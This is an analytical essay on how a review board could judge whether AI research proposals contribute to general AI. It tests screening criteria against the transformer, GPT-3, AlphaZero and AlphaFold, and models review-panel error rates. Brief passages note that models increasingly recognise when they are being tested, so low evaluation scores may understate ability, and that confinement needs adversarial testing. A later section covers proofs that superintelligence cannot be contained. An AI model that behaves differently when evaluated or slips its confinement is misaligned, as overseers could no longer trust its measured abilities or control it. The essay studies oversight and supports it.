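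A rule about further training would not cover some of this learning. The book's treaty counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, but its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. A system that writes notes to itself and reads them before its next task may become more capable without any change to its parameters, so a board would have to ask about stored notes and instructions separately.

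A developer can make a language model more autonomous by adding goals and tools, without any further training. A proposal should therefore state which accounts, networks and devices the system could use, how long it would run without supervision, and which actions would need a person's approval.

A developer could avoid scrutiny by splitting the work into two proposals that each look harmless, first for a model that only answers questions and later for software that connects "an approved model" to the internet. Users might also add tools that the developer never mentioned. A board could respond by judging a model with the most powerful tools that people are likely to give it, but this cautious approach would make many ordinary models look dangerous. Alternatively, it could approve a model for specified tools only and require a new application for others. The board could enforce that rule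 while the developer runs the model on its own computers, but hardly at all once the developer has published the weights.

Even an honest description of safeguards can be wrong. Someone proposing the test that led to the Hugging Face attack could have described its environment as isolated in good faith. If a project depends on confinement, the board would need evidence that somebody has tried to break the confinement.

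### AI systems that improve AI

If a project uses AI systems to do AI research, the board may have less time to correct a mistake. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect. Few people have the expertise to advance the field, which limits how many projects can go ahead at once. AI systems that could do this work would be easy to copy, so a group that had them would need only chips to run more projects.

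A board should ask applicants who chooses the experiments, who runs them, and whether a person must approve a change before it goes into the next model. It should also ask whether the proposed system could do AI research itself, whatever its official purpose. Asking only whether applicants use AI in their research would be useless, because many programmers now work with AI assistants and a large share of applicants with harmless projects would truthfully answer yes.

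Scher suggests two limits that an agreement might set on new models. No more than 5 per cent of the training tokens could be computer code, and the finished model would have to score below some ceiling on tests of AI research ability. A reviewer could check the planned share of code in a proposal, but this is a crude measure, since 5 per cent of the 2 trillion tokens in the earlier example is still 100 billion tokens of code. The code limit would also rule out a specialised programming assistant while allowing a much larger general model with just as much knowledge of programming.

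The ceiling on test scores addresses the concern more directly, but it applies only after training. Scher acknowledges that evaluators cannot yet put an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A low score would therefore not prove that a model cannot do AI research.

### A reconstructed decision procedure

The following procedure is a reconstruction that combines the EU indicator, the treaty categories and the questions about control. None of the works above contains it. A full review means a meeting of the whole board and does not imply a ban.

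1. **Check for an existing model.** If the project only applies a model that the board has already reviewed, without further training, go to step 5.
2. **Estimate the scale.** Include the compute behind any model that the project starts from or imitates. If the total exceeds 10^23 FLOP and the system generates language, or images or video from text, presume that it is general and hold a full review. The applicants may rebut the presumption by showing that the data and training will confine the system to a few tasks.
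3. **Examine the method, whatever the scale.** Hold a full review if the project seeks a new or more efficient way of training AI systems, unless there is good evidence that the method depends on one domain.
4. **Read the stated aim.** Hold a full review if the team wants to build general AI. Give no credit for a narrow aim.
5. **Examine control.** Hold a full review if the system could learn new kinds of task after release, take consequential actions without a person's approval, or carry out AI research. This applies to narrow systems too.
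6. **Clear the rest, as described.** The team must return to the board if the compute, data, method or tools change significantly.

The 10-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would go to full review at step 2. The hundred small training runs would pass step 2 but be stopped at step 3. A compute test alone would have let them through.

The panel would need to lower the threshold in step 2 regularly, for the reasons Scher and colleagues give. Step 3 is the weakest part of the procedure because it depends on evidence about transfer that a new project will often lack. Projects without that evidence go to full review by default, and they could include a large part of the research on machine learning methods. Reversing the default would shorten the queue but let through the small projects that the step exists to catch.

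## Hard cases for the criteria

Well-known past projects offer a rough test of these criteria because their outcomes are now known. Suppose a board had applied the six-step procedure to them, knowing only what the researchers knew when they started. This test is easier than the board's real job would be, because the procedure draws on rules that people wrote after seeing large language models, and the papers report results that a proposal could only have predicted.

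### The transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer mainly as a better and faster way to train translation systems. Most earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time, and each step depended on the one before. During training, a transformer compares all the words in a sentence at once to find which matter most to each other, so many processors can share the work.

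The team trained on pairs of translated sentences, 4.5 million for English and German and 36 million for English and French. Training the larger model took three and a half days on eight chips, or about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a four-thousandth of the EU threshold. A board would have seen a small project with a narrow aim, specialised data and no power to act on the world, and its only reason to order a full review would have been the method.

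With little adjustment, the design built for translation also learned to analyse English grammar almost as well as the best specialised program trained on the same sentences (91.3 against 91.7). Vaswani and colleagues planned to apply it to images, audio and video as well. A board that had asked for an experiment on transfer would have had a clear warning that the design might be general.

A 2017 panel would probably have cleared the project behind "Attention Is All You Need" even after a full review. The paper compares its results with those of five other recent translation designs, and the teams behind those could hardly have proved that their methods worked only for translation. All six projects would have gone to full review, and the panel would have had little reason to think that this one mattered far more than the rest.

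A board that went by stated aims would have flagged *One Model To Learn Them All* (2017) rather than the transformer paper from the same month, although OpenAI went on to build its language models on the transformer. Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, all seven of whom had also worked on the transformer, asked whether a single model could solve tasks across several domains. They trained one network on eight tasks, including speech recognition, image captioning and translation. Training it to classify photographs slightly improved its analysis of grammar, which is the kind of transfer a board would be looking for. But the network was a mediocre translator, scoring 21.2 from English to German, compared with 26.0 for the best earlier system they cite and 28.4 for the transformer.

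### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. Despite how it sounds, this task is no narrower than translation. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that web pages contain translations, summaries and answered questions, so a model that gets good enough at predicting them will begin to learn those tasks too. The team wanted "more general systems which can perform many tasks" and made its data as varied as possible.

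A board that looked only at the training objective would have approved GPT-2 without a full review, but one that read the aim and the description of the data would have held one. The compute threshold would not have triggered that review. At about four characters per token, the training text was about 10 billion tokens, so training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on it once takes about 9 × 10^19 FLOP. Reaching the threshold would have taken more than a thousand passes through the text.

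The finished system was broad but weak. It matched or beat three of four earlier systems at answering questions about a passage, without the 127,000 training examples they had used, but it scored only 4 per cent on a test of factual knowledge.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, scaled up much the same design to 175 billion parameters to build GPT-3. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, puts the training text at 300 billion tokens, which gives an estimate of 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9), or about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, three times the threshold. A board that reviewed only methods might well have missed GPT-3, because Brown and colleagues describe their approach as a fairly straightforward enlargement of GPT-2. A board needs to check both method and compute, since a compute test alone would miss the transformer.

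GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request, without any change to its parameters. On a trivia test it scored 64.3 per cent with instructions alone and 71.2 per cent with examples. The higher score was a record, even against models trained for the test under the same conditions. If a board had asked beforehand whether GPT-3 would learn new kinds of task after release, the team would have had to answer "perhaps", since it was running the experiment to find out.

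OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, argues that nobody can control such research without slowing AI as a whole, because the innovations behind it are central to the field. OpenAI, as a developer, has an interest in saying so, but the transformer supports the argument, because a board strict enough to stop the transformer would probably have had to stop its five rivals as well.

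### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero would have looked more general in a proposal than it turned out to be. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) set out to show that one general-purpose algorithm could master many difficult domains. AlphaZero begins with random moves, plays against itself, and adjusts its network to predict the winner and the moves its look-ahead search selects. The team used almost identical settings for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the practice games. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture can play all three games, so a panel might not have predicted this.

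*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a later DeepMind system that learns how a game behaves without being given the rules. MuZero predicts only what it needs for planning: the next reward, the best move and the likely outcome. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and beat the previous best system at 42 of 57 Atari video games.

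A panel would have sent both AlphaZero and MuZero to full review because of their method and aim. A method that can learn 60 games is a natural candidate for the "potentially general" class. Yet each board-game network played only its own game, and later uses include modest ones such as video compression, which *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites. On this evidence, restricting AlphaZero would have prevented little danger. This judgement is provisional because companies now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, and it is unclear how much of that work derives from AlphaZero.

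### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is an extremely narrow system that is extremely skilled at predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that its median error in a blind contest was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

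A board could have predicted with some confidence that the system would be narrow, because the team built biology into the design. The network compares related proteins and applies geometric constraints that any real molecule must satisfy. Those parts account for most of what is new about the method.

AlphaFold shares a good deal with GPT-3. It uses attention, the transformer's central mechanism, and it is trained partly by filling in hidden pieces of a sequence, an exercise taken from language models. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a biology review, describes it as two transformers. A board that classified projects by architecture would have grouped AlphaFold with GPT-3, putting at risk work that earned Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) applied AlphaFold to almost all human proteins in *Highly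 accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. Decades of experiments had covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids in those proteins.

The table gives the likely result under each criterion. "Review" means that the criterion alone would have sent the project to the full board.

| Project | Compute and outputs | Method | Stated aim | Control | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
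| Transformer (2017) | Pass | Review | Pass | Pass | Basis of GPT-2 and GPT-3 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Pass | Doubtful: known design, new use | Review | Pass | GPT-3 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Review | Probably pass | Review | Doubtful: might learn tasks from examples | Today's general-purpose models |
| AlphaZero (2017) and MuZero (2019) | Pass: game moves only | Review | Review | Pass | Better game programs, video compression |
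| AlphaFold (2021) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Structures for most human proteins |

The procedure correctly clears AlphaFold as narrow and flags every other case for closer review. But it raises more concerns about AlphaZero than about the transformer, which mattered far more to general AI. A board can use the criteria to decide which projects to discuss, but not to rank them by importance.

### Three projects of the present kind

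All of these teams trained their own systems from scratch. A board in 2026 would mostly see projects that start from a general-purpose model or change how people build and use one.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a general-purpose model to draft discharge letters. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a model's parameters, typically on thousands of examples of one task. Step 2 would normally send this project to full review because of the compute used to train the original model, even though the hospital has added nothing general. Brown and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning can make a model so specialised that it performs poorly outside its examples. *Multi-Task Deep Learning for Legal Document Translation, Summarization and Multi-Label Classification* (2018) describes an early parallel, a legal tool that uses Kaiser and colleagues' multi-domain design. Only the original design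 was a reasonable subject for a board. The hospital's project would deserve a closer look if the tool could order drugs without a doctor's approval.

Suppose a small company writes software that lets an existing model work for days. The program gives the model a goal, carries out the action the model chooses, saves the result in a file of notes, and prompts the model for the next one. It also checks for mistakes and tries again. The project uses no training compute because the company doesn't train a model.

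The software's checks can greatly increase the share of long jobs a model completes successfully. If a job has 500 steps, the model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, the model would complete about 0.7 per cent of such jobs without checks. If the software catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, the share rises to about 61 per cent.

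Software can also improve the quality of each step. *Dive into Deep Learning* reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt got unchanged language models to reason decently, and Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero played better when it had longer to search. The benefit varies by task, though. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that longer searches helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari games, where the gains soon levelled off.

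The third project is a method that halves the compute needed for training. The transformer achieved a larger saving, beating the best earlier single model at English–French translation with less than a quarter of the training compute. A halving equals about seven and a half months of progress at the rate Scher and colleagues cite.

The effect of a method that halves training costs depends on who uses it. A university might train an ordinary model for half the money, which changes little. A leading company might keep its budget and effectively double the scale of its next model. The proposal would read the same in both cases, even though the method could be harmless in one and significant in the other.

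### From classification to what a project adds

For all three cases, it makes more sense to ask whether a project adds breadth, autonomy or self-improvement to what already exists. The original question, whether the project is narrow or potentially general, works badly for them.

| Project | Narrow or potentially general? | Added breadth | Added autonomy | Added self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
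| Hospital tool | General, if the base model counts | None | None, if a doctor approves each letter | None |
| Software layer | Unclear, because it trains nothing | Some, through longer and more complex tasks | A great deal | Some, if it can do AI research |
| Cheaper training | Potentially general | None directly, but larger models become affordable | None directly | Some, if AI systems use it to train their successors |

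Using the new question, a panel would clear the hospital's proposal and flag the software layer, which seems right. The question doesn't settle the third case, because a training method adds something only when somebody uses it. It would also have been no better than the old question for judging the transformer, which in 2017 added a faster way to translate.

The criteria leave out skill, so a board could miss a project that makes a model much better at hacking without adding breadth or autonomy. The board could not review every improvement in skill, because most good research produces one. It could ask separately about the abilities that *Superintelligence Strategy* singles out, such as hacking and virology.

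A board that compares each project with what exists can also miss gradual change. If each of 20 successive projects lets systems work alone for 5 per cent longer than before, none of them stands out, but together they multiply the time by about 2.7. The board would need to compare each project with the systems that existed on a fixed date as well as with the previous project. It would also have to decide whether "what exists" includes models that companies have built but not released. If it does, a company could justify a risky release by pointing to a model that only its own staff can use.

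### Drexler's argument from many services

Gradual change is most troubling for a board if general ability never appears in any single project. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that this could happen. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform some task, and objects to picturing it as one mind with its own goals.

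Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides, gives the argument in steps:

1. AI systems perform tasks, which means that they provide services.
2. AI systems come from research and development, which also consists of tasks.
3. People can automate those tasks, and this makes AI technology improve recursively.
4. The result is a comprehensive range of services, including the service of developing new ones.

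Drexler concludes that "automated service development is general intelligence". A collection of services that can produce new ones on demand can do what people expect of AGI, even if no single service can do much alone. Shah's (2019) summary of the work, *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives translation and medical diagnosis as examples of services and notes that an intelligence explosion could come before any single general agent.

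GPT-2 appeared a month after Drexler's slides, and the field has since relied more on large general-purpose models than on thousands of separate services. His argument is therefore weaker as a forecast, but it still holds as an account of what is possible, and developers do combine models with search tools, databases and other models.

A board that reviewed proposals one at a time would have trouble noticing when narrow services could be combined into a potentially general system. It might separately approve narrow services that write test problems, clean data, tune training runs and find errors in code. A company could then connect them with a simple program that sends each job to the right service, and could write that program without calling it research.

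Sotala and Yampolskiy's limit on the speed-up of AI development is 1/*h*, where *h* is the human share of the work, so the effect of an automation project depends on how many others came before it. Suppose each of 19 projects automates another 5 per cent of the original work. The first raises the limit from 1 to about 1.05, and the nineteenth raises it from 10 to 20. The two proposals might look equally harmless, and a panel could not learn of the difference from the nineteenth proposal alone, because it depends on what other teams have done in between.

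The board could partly solve the problem by keeping a public record of which AI research tasks machines can already do. Reviewers could then see how much human work remains and become stricter as it shrinks. They would need reliable figures from companies, and would have to review the systems companies build by combining services as well as new research.

Drexler thinks a collection of services need not be as dangerous as a single agent, because each service can have a limited task and people can direct the whole. If he is right, a board that failed to notice the collection growing would have missed something less dangerous than the machine Yampolskiy and Fox feared. But Drexler warns that such services could make dangerous agents easier to build, and that researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging among them. A board would therefore still want to know how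 far the collection had grown.

### Repeated review and its limits

The best way for a board to handle all these cases is to review a project in stages. It could approve the first experiments, then review the project again before the team trains a much larger model, moves into a new domain, adds tools or lets AI systems take over part of the research. Reviewers would then need to predict only the next stage, and they could use the results of the previous one to do so.

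The case of GPT-3 suggests that a board could assess a large model by examining smaller versions first. Brown and colleagues also trained versions with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. If a board had examined those before the largest run, it would have seen that bigger models gained more from examples in the prompt, which was the best available sign of what GPT-3 would do.

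OpenAI tried something similar with GPT-2. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how the company published four sizes of the model over nine months while it and outside partners studied the effects. OpenAI considered how easily people could use each version, how soon others might build the same thing, and whether anyone was misusing it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's own account, reports minimal evidence of misuse and gives this as one reason for publishing the larger models.

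However, OpenAI was judging its own product. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that critics don't have to fear losing access. It acknowledges that even a staged release may not reveal every use.

The largest GPT-2 already existed when the staged release began, so the process controlled publication but not training. About six months after the final stage, Brown and colleagues described a model more than a hundred times as large. The absence of misuse so far concerned only GPT-2 and was little evidence about the larger model. A research board would have to review each training run before it began, and each refusal would become harder as the developer's investment grew.

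A later review is also useless if the earlier decision cannot be reversed. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own computers, planning to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked them after 12 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that research on social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

The transformer shows a more basic weakness in repeated review, which follows projects even though ideas move between them. Vaswani and most of his colleagues worked at Google, and they published their design and code. If the board had called the team back a year later to ask about its translation system, it might have heard only about translation. Meanwhile, OpenAI had taken up the design for a different purpose. If GPT-2 had then come before the board, it could have restricted OpenAI's training runs but not the transformer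 itself, which was already public.

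## How often a panel would judge wrongly

A review board can err by judging a harmless proposal dangerous (a false alarm) or a dangerous proposal harmless (a miss). Nobody knows how often an AI board would make either error, because no such board has a record to examine. The evidence is indirect and consists of theorems about what any procedure can decide, studies of how consistently other panels judge, and old AI forecasts that people can now check.

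### Can any procedure recognise a dangerous program?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. Their proof relies on the halting problem, Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no general procedure can tell which programs eventually stop. The argument has four steps:

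1. Suppose that somebody has a checker that correctly decides whether any given program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and write a new one that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if T finishes, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
4. Anyone could therefore use the checker to find out whether T finishes. Turing proved that this is impossible for every T, so the checker cannot exist.

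Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that nobody can calculate in general whether such a machine is safe. They add that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". They base this on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. They treat superintelligence as such a property. If they are right, a board could not have a general test for superintelligence, even with applicants' complete code.

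The claim about superintelligence is less secure than the proof about harm. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on what output a program gives for each input. Intelligence seems to depend on speed as well. If two programs gave identical answers, one within a second and the other after a million years, few people would call the slow one superintelligent. Rice's theorem does not apply to a property that only one of them has.

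Yampolskiy argues in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that nobody can predict every decision of a superintelligent machine. A person who could would be able to make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the machine, but a superintelligent machine is by definition more intelligent than any person.

Yampolskiy's result weakens his own proposal less than it might seem to, because it rules out only complete prediction. He accepts that people can predict better than chance and can often foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps. Deep Blue's developers did not know its next move, but they knew the move would be aimed at winning. A board needs this coarser foresight, since it has to decide what sort of system a project could produce, not what the system will do at each moment.

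### The reply that a board judges particular projects

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk object that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The researchers also think engineers could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs.

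One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples supports this reply. They describe a puzzle about very simple computers with a fixed number of internal states. The puzzle is to find which of them writes the most symbols before it stops. No procedure can solve it for every number of states. When they published, the five-state case was still open, with about 40 computers left unclassified. An online group of mathematicians and programmers settled it in 2024. Solving this one small case took hard work, but the general theorem did not rule it out.

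A board could adopt a rule of approving only systems that come with a proof of safety. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) suggest that engineers build AI from components and operations already proved safe, and guarantee that it always stops. Someone could then in principle check a network by trying every input, but this is infeasible for anything large, because an input of only 100 bits has about 10^30 possible values. As an alternative that needs less computation, they propose a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one. They consider defining "unacceptable" the main difficulty. They concede that the guarantee may fail once a developer runs the model in a loop as an agent, and the projects that most worry a board often involve such agents.

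Gumbau Mezquita goes further, arguing that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system's safety will survive the next time it modifies itself, though he accepts that people may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment. He says only systems that have stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and he calls those narrow. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its definition of "narrow" is unusual because it would include a frozen language model that can write software, translate and answer medical questions. His argument is a good reason for a board to ask about self-modification, but it doesn't support sorting projects by breadth.

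All of these theorems also assume a checker that has the complete program and unlimited time. A board has only a description of a program that nobody has written yet, so its main problem is missing information, which theorems about computation can neither reduce nor increase.

Under the theorems, a panel can still choose which errors it makes. For example, a panel that refuses everything never misses a dangerous project. Undecidability rules out a procedure that always reaches a verdict and never misses a dangerous project or refuses a safe one. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could at best make the error rate very small, but not zero. The error rate of a human panel is an empirical question.

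### One protocol, 43 review boards

A medical study at several hospitals often needs approval from each hospital's review board, so the boards' decisions on the same study can be compared. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) followed one observational study through the boards for 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Every board reviewed the same protocol under the same federal rules. One exempted the study from review, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required full review, and one rejected it as too risky.

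Two of these boards picked at random would have treated the study differently about 44 per cent of the time. Only one board refused to let the study go ahead, and the disagreement was mainly about how much scrutiny it needed. An AI board would have to make this kind of judgement whenever it decided which proposals to send to full review.

Boards disagreed less in a second case. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, report that 12 of 14 boards approved a hospital improvement study by expedited review and the other two took it to a full meeting. They attribute delays in submitting the study partly to unclear definitions and differing readings of the rules. Both studies carried little risk, so neither shows how boards handle a dangerous one. But Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact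 Requirements*, conclude from the wider literature that review outcomes can vary a great deal even for a well-defined question, such as how a study affects its subjects. A project's contribution to general AI is far less well defined.

This variation would seriously weaken a system of local boards if applicants could choose among them. If each of ten boards had a 90 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous project, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would stop it would be 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. A team willing to try every board would probably find one that let the project through.

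### Two committees for the same papers

The best evidence on how consistently experts judge AI research comes from NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers had two committees independently judge about a tenth of the papers submitted. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment as programme chairs, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). In 2021 the organisers copied papers chosen at random, gave each copy its own reviewers and chairs, and did not tell the committees about the experiment.

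| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two verdicts | 166 | 882 |
| Opposite verdicts | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Opposite verdicts expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but about half of the papers they accepted would have been rejected if the organisers had run the process again. Many of the disputed papers were borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues treated close calls as agreement, the share of opposite verdicts in 2021 fell to 16 per cent. But for 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. A unanimous vote on a review board would therefore be weaker evidence than it might seem.

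Agreement was worst when the committees had to pick out a small group. One recommended 29 papers for special presentation and the other 25, but they agreed on only three, which was 8 per cent better than chance on Beygelzimer and colleagues' measure. An AI board would also have to pick out a small group, since most proposals are presumably harmless.

Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns, which is closer to a board's work. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers on average, so the reviewers agreed only slightly on what to look for. The overlap may be small because reviewers missed most of the papers that deserved a flag or because they flagged many that did not, and only an independent check of the papers could show which.

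These experiments measure consistency, not accuracy. A paper's merit is partly a matter of taste, whereas a project either contributes to dangerous AI or doesn't, even if nobody can tell for years. Consistency still limits accuracy, because when two panels give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. Their average error rate must therefore be at least half their rate of disagreement. If there had been a right decision on each NeurIPS paper, the 2021 committees would have been wrong at least 11.5 per cent of the time on average. Their error rate could have been much higher, because two panels with the same blind spot can make the same mistake.

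### Do experts see progress coming?

A board's members would need some idea of what AI research is likely to achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, tested this with a tournament in 2022. The participants included experts in several fields and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute compared their forecasts with what had happened since:

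| Result by mid-2025 | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a test of mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

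Both groups underestimated progress on all four. The experts did better, which gives some support to Yampolskiy and Fox's idea of a panel of specialists, but even they gave the actual results an average probability of only about 25 per cent. A panel that similarly underestimated progress would tend to miss potentially general systems, because it would expect too little from the projects it reviewed.

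Four results are a small sample, and they are not independent, since the same advances in language models raised all four scores. Forecasting the outcome of a single proposal is also probably harder than forecasting a test score, because a panel must guess whether one particular team will be responsible for an advance, while a test forecaster only has to predict how well somebody will do.

Researchers also find it hard to foresee the effects of their own work. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which nanoscientists applying for grants had to list any environmental, health or social risks. Most listed minor ones, such as laboratory safety. Very few mentioned effects on the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, some said they had felt unqualified for the task. The applicants who thought more widely had brought in specialists from other disciplines,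 and an AI board could require applicants to do the same.

### The arithmetic of rare danger

Even an accurate panel would raise mostly false alarms if dangerous proposals are rare. Nobody has measured the real figures, so these are invented. Suppose that a panel receives 10,000 proposals, of which 20 are dangerous, and that it catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 18 dangerous proposals and 499 that are not dangerous.

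- It flags 0.9 × 20 = 18 dangerous proposals and misses 2.
- It also flags 0.05 × 9,980 = 499 harmless ones.
- Of the 517 flagged proposals, 18 are dangerous, or about 3.5 per cent.

The general formula for the share of flagged proposals that are dangerous is

share = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

- ***p*** is the share of all proposals that are dangerous, here 0.002.
- ***s*** is the share of dangerous proposals that the panel catches, here 0.9.
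- ***f*** is the share of harmless proposals that it wrongly flags, here 0.05.

The result depends heavily on *p*, the figure a board would know least about. If 200 of the 10,000 proposals were dangerous, about 27 per cent of the same panel's flags would be correct. If only two were dangerous, about 0.4 per cent would be correct.

If a single miss could be catastrophic, the chance of missing any dangerous proposal matters more than the average number missed. If the panel catches each dangerous proposal with probability *s*, and its verdicts are independent, its chance of catching all *n* is *s*^*n*. With *s* = 0.9 and *n* = 20, that chance is about 12 per cent, so the panel would very probably miss at least one. It would need to catch about 99.5 per cent of dangerous proposals to have a 90 per cent chance of missing none.

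A board could become stricter, meaning quicker to flag, or it could add a second panel. The table compares some possibilities, again with invented rates and independent errors:

| Arrangement | Harmless proposals flagged | Dangerous share of flags | Average misses | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original panel (catches 90%, wrongly flags 5%) | 499 | 3.5% | 2 | 12% |
| Stricter panel (95%, 15%) | 1,497 | 1.3% | 1 | 36% |
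| Very strict panel (99%, 30%) | 2,994 | 0.7% | 0.2 | 82% |
| Two original panels, and both must flag | 25 | 39% | 3.8 | 1.5% |
| Two original panels, and either can flag | 973 | 2.0% | 0.2 | 82% |
| Very strict screening, then a careful second panel (95%, 5%) | 150 | 11% | 1.2 | 29% |

A second panel can make the board safer or less safe, depending on the rule for combining the verdicts. If both panels must object, nearly all the false alarms disappear but misses almost double. If either can object, the board catches as many dangerous proposals as the very strict panel, with about a third of the false alarms. The last arrangement makes fewer errors of both kinds than the original panel, but the second panel has to read about 3,000 proposals carefully and be as accurate as the figures assume.

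The most doubtful assumption is that the two panels err independently. Two panels in 2017 would probably both have cleared the transformer, because neither could have known what OpenAI would do with it. If the second panel always misses the same projects as the first, acting on an objection from either panel adds false alarms and catches nothing extra. Two panels with different kinds of members, or different evidence, would help more than two similar panels.

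Shared errors also change how one panel's misses are distributed. In the extreme case, a single blind spot would determine the verdict on all 20 dangerous proposals, and the original panel would have a 90 per cent chance of catching them all and a 10 per cent chance of missing them all. It would still miss two on average, but a bad result would be far worse than if its errors were independent.

A board could not easily find out which of these situations it was in. It would know which 517 proposals it had flagged, but not that two of the 9,483 it had cleared were misses. If it re-examined 500 of the cleared proposals at random, it would have only about a 10 per cent chance of picking at least one of the two. It would also learn little from its refusals, because nobody discovers what a banned project would have led to. The board could measure its consistency more easily. It could send a tenth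 of its proposals to two panels, as NeurIPS did, and mix in old proposals whose outcomes its members do not recognise.

### Which error is worse, and for whom?

A miss seems obviously worse than a false alarm if it could lead to human extinction, but whether a stricter panel is justified depends on how much worse. In the table, moving from the original panel to the stricter one prevents one miss and adds 998 false alarms, so the move is worthwhile if a miss does more than 998 times as much harm as a false alarm. The very strict panel adds more false alarms for each further miss it prevents. Moving to it prevents another 0.8 misses and adds 1,497 false alarms, so a miss would have to do about 1,900 times as much harm as a false alarm to justify it.

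By the same reasoning, the panel should flag an individual proposal if its probability of being dangerous exceeds 1/(*R* + 1), where a miss is *R* times as bad as a false alarm. If *R* is 999, the threshold is one in a thousand.

*R* should depend on how likely a miss is to end in catastrophe. Someone convinced that every miss means extinction could set *R* so high that the panel had to flag everything, which would amount to a general ban. But a dangerous project that the panel misses may fail, or later reviewers may catch it. If many teams are pursuing the same idea, stopping one may only delay the result until another finds it. If one miss in a thousand ends in catastrophe, *R* should be a thousandth of what it would be if every miss did. Disagreements about how strict a board should be may come from disagreements about this probability.

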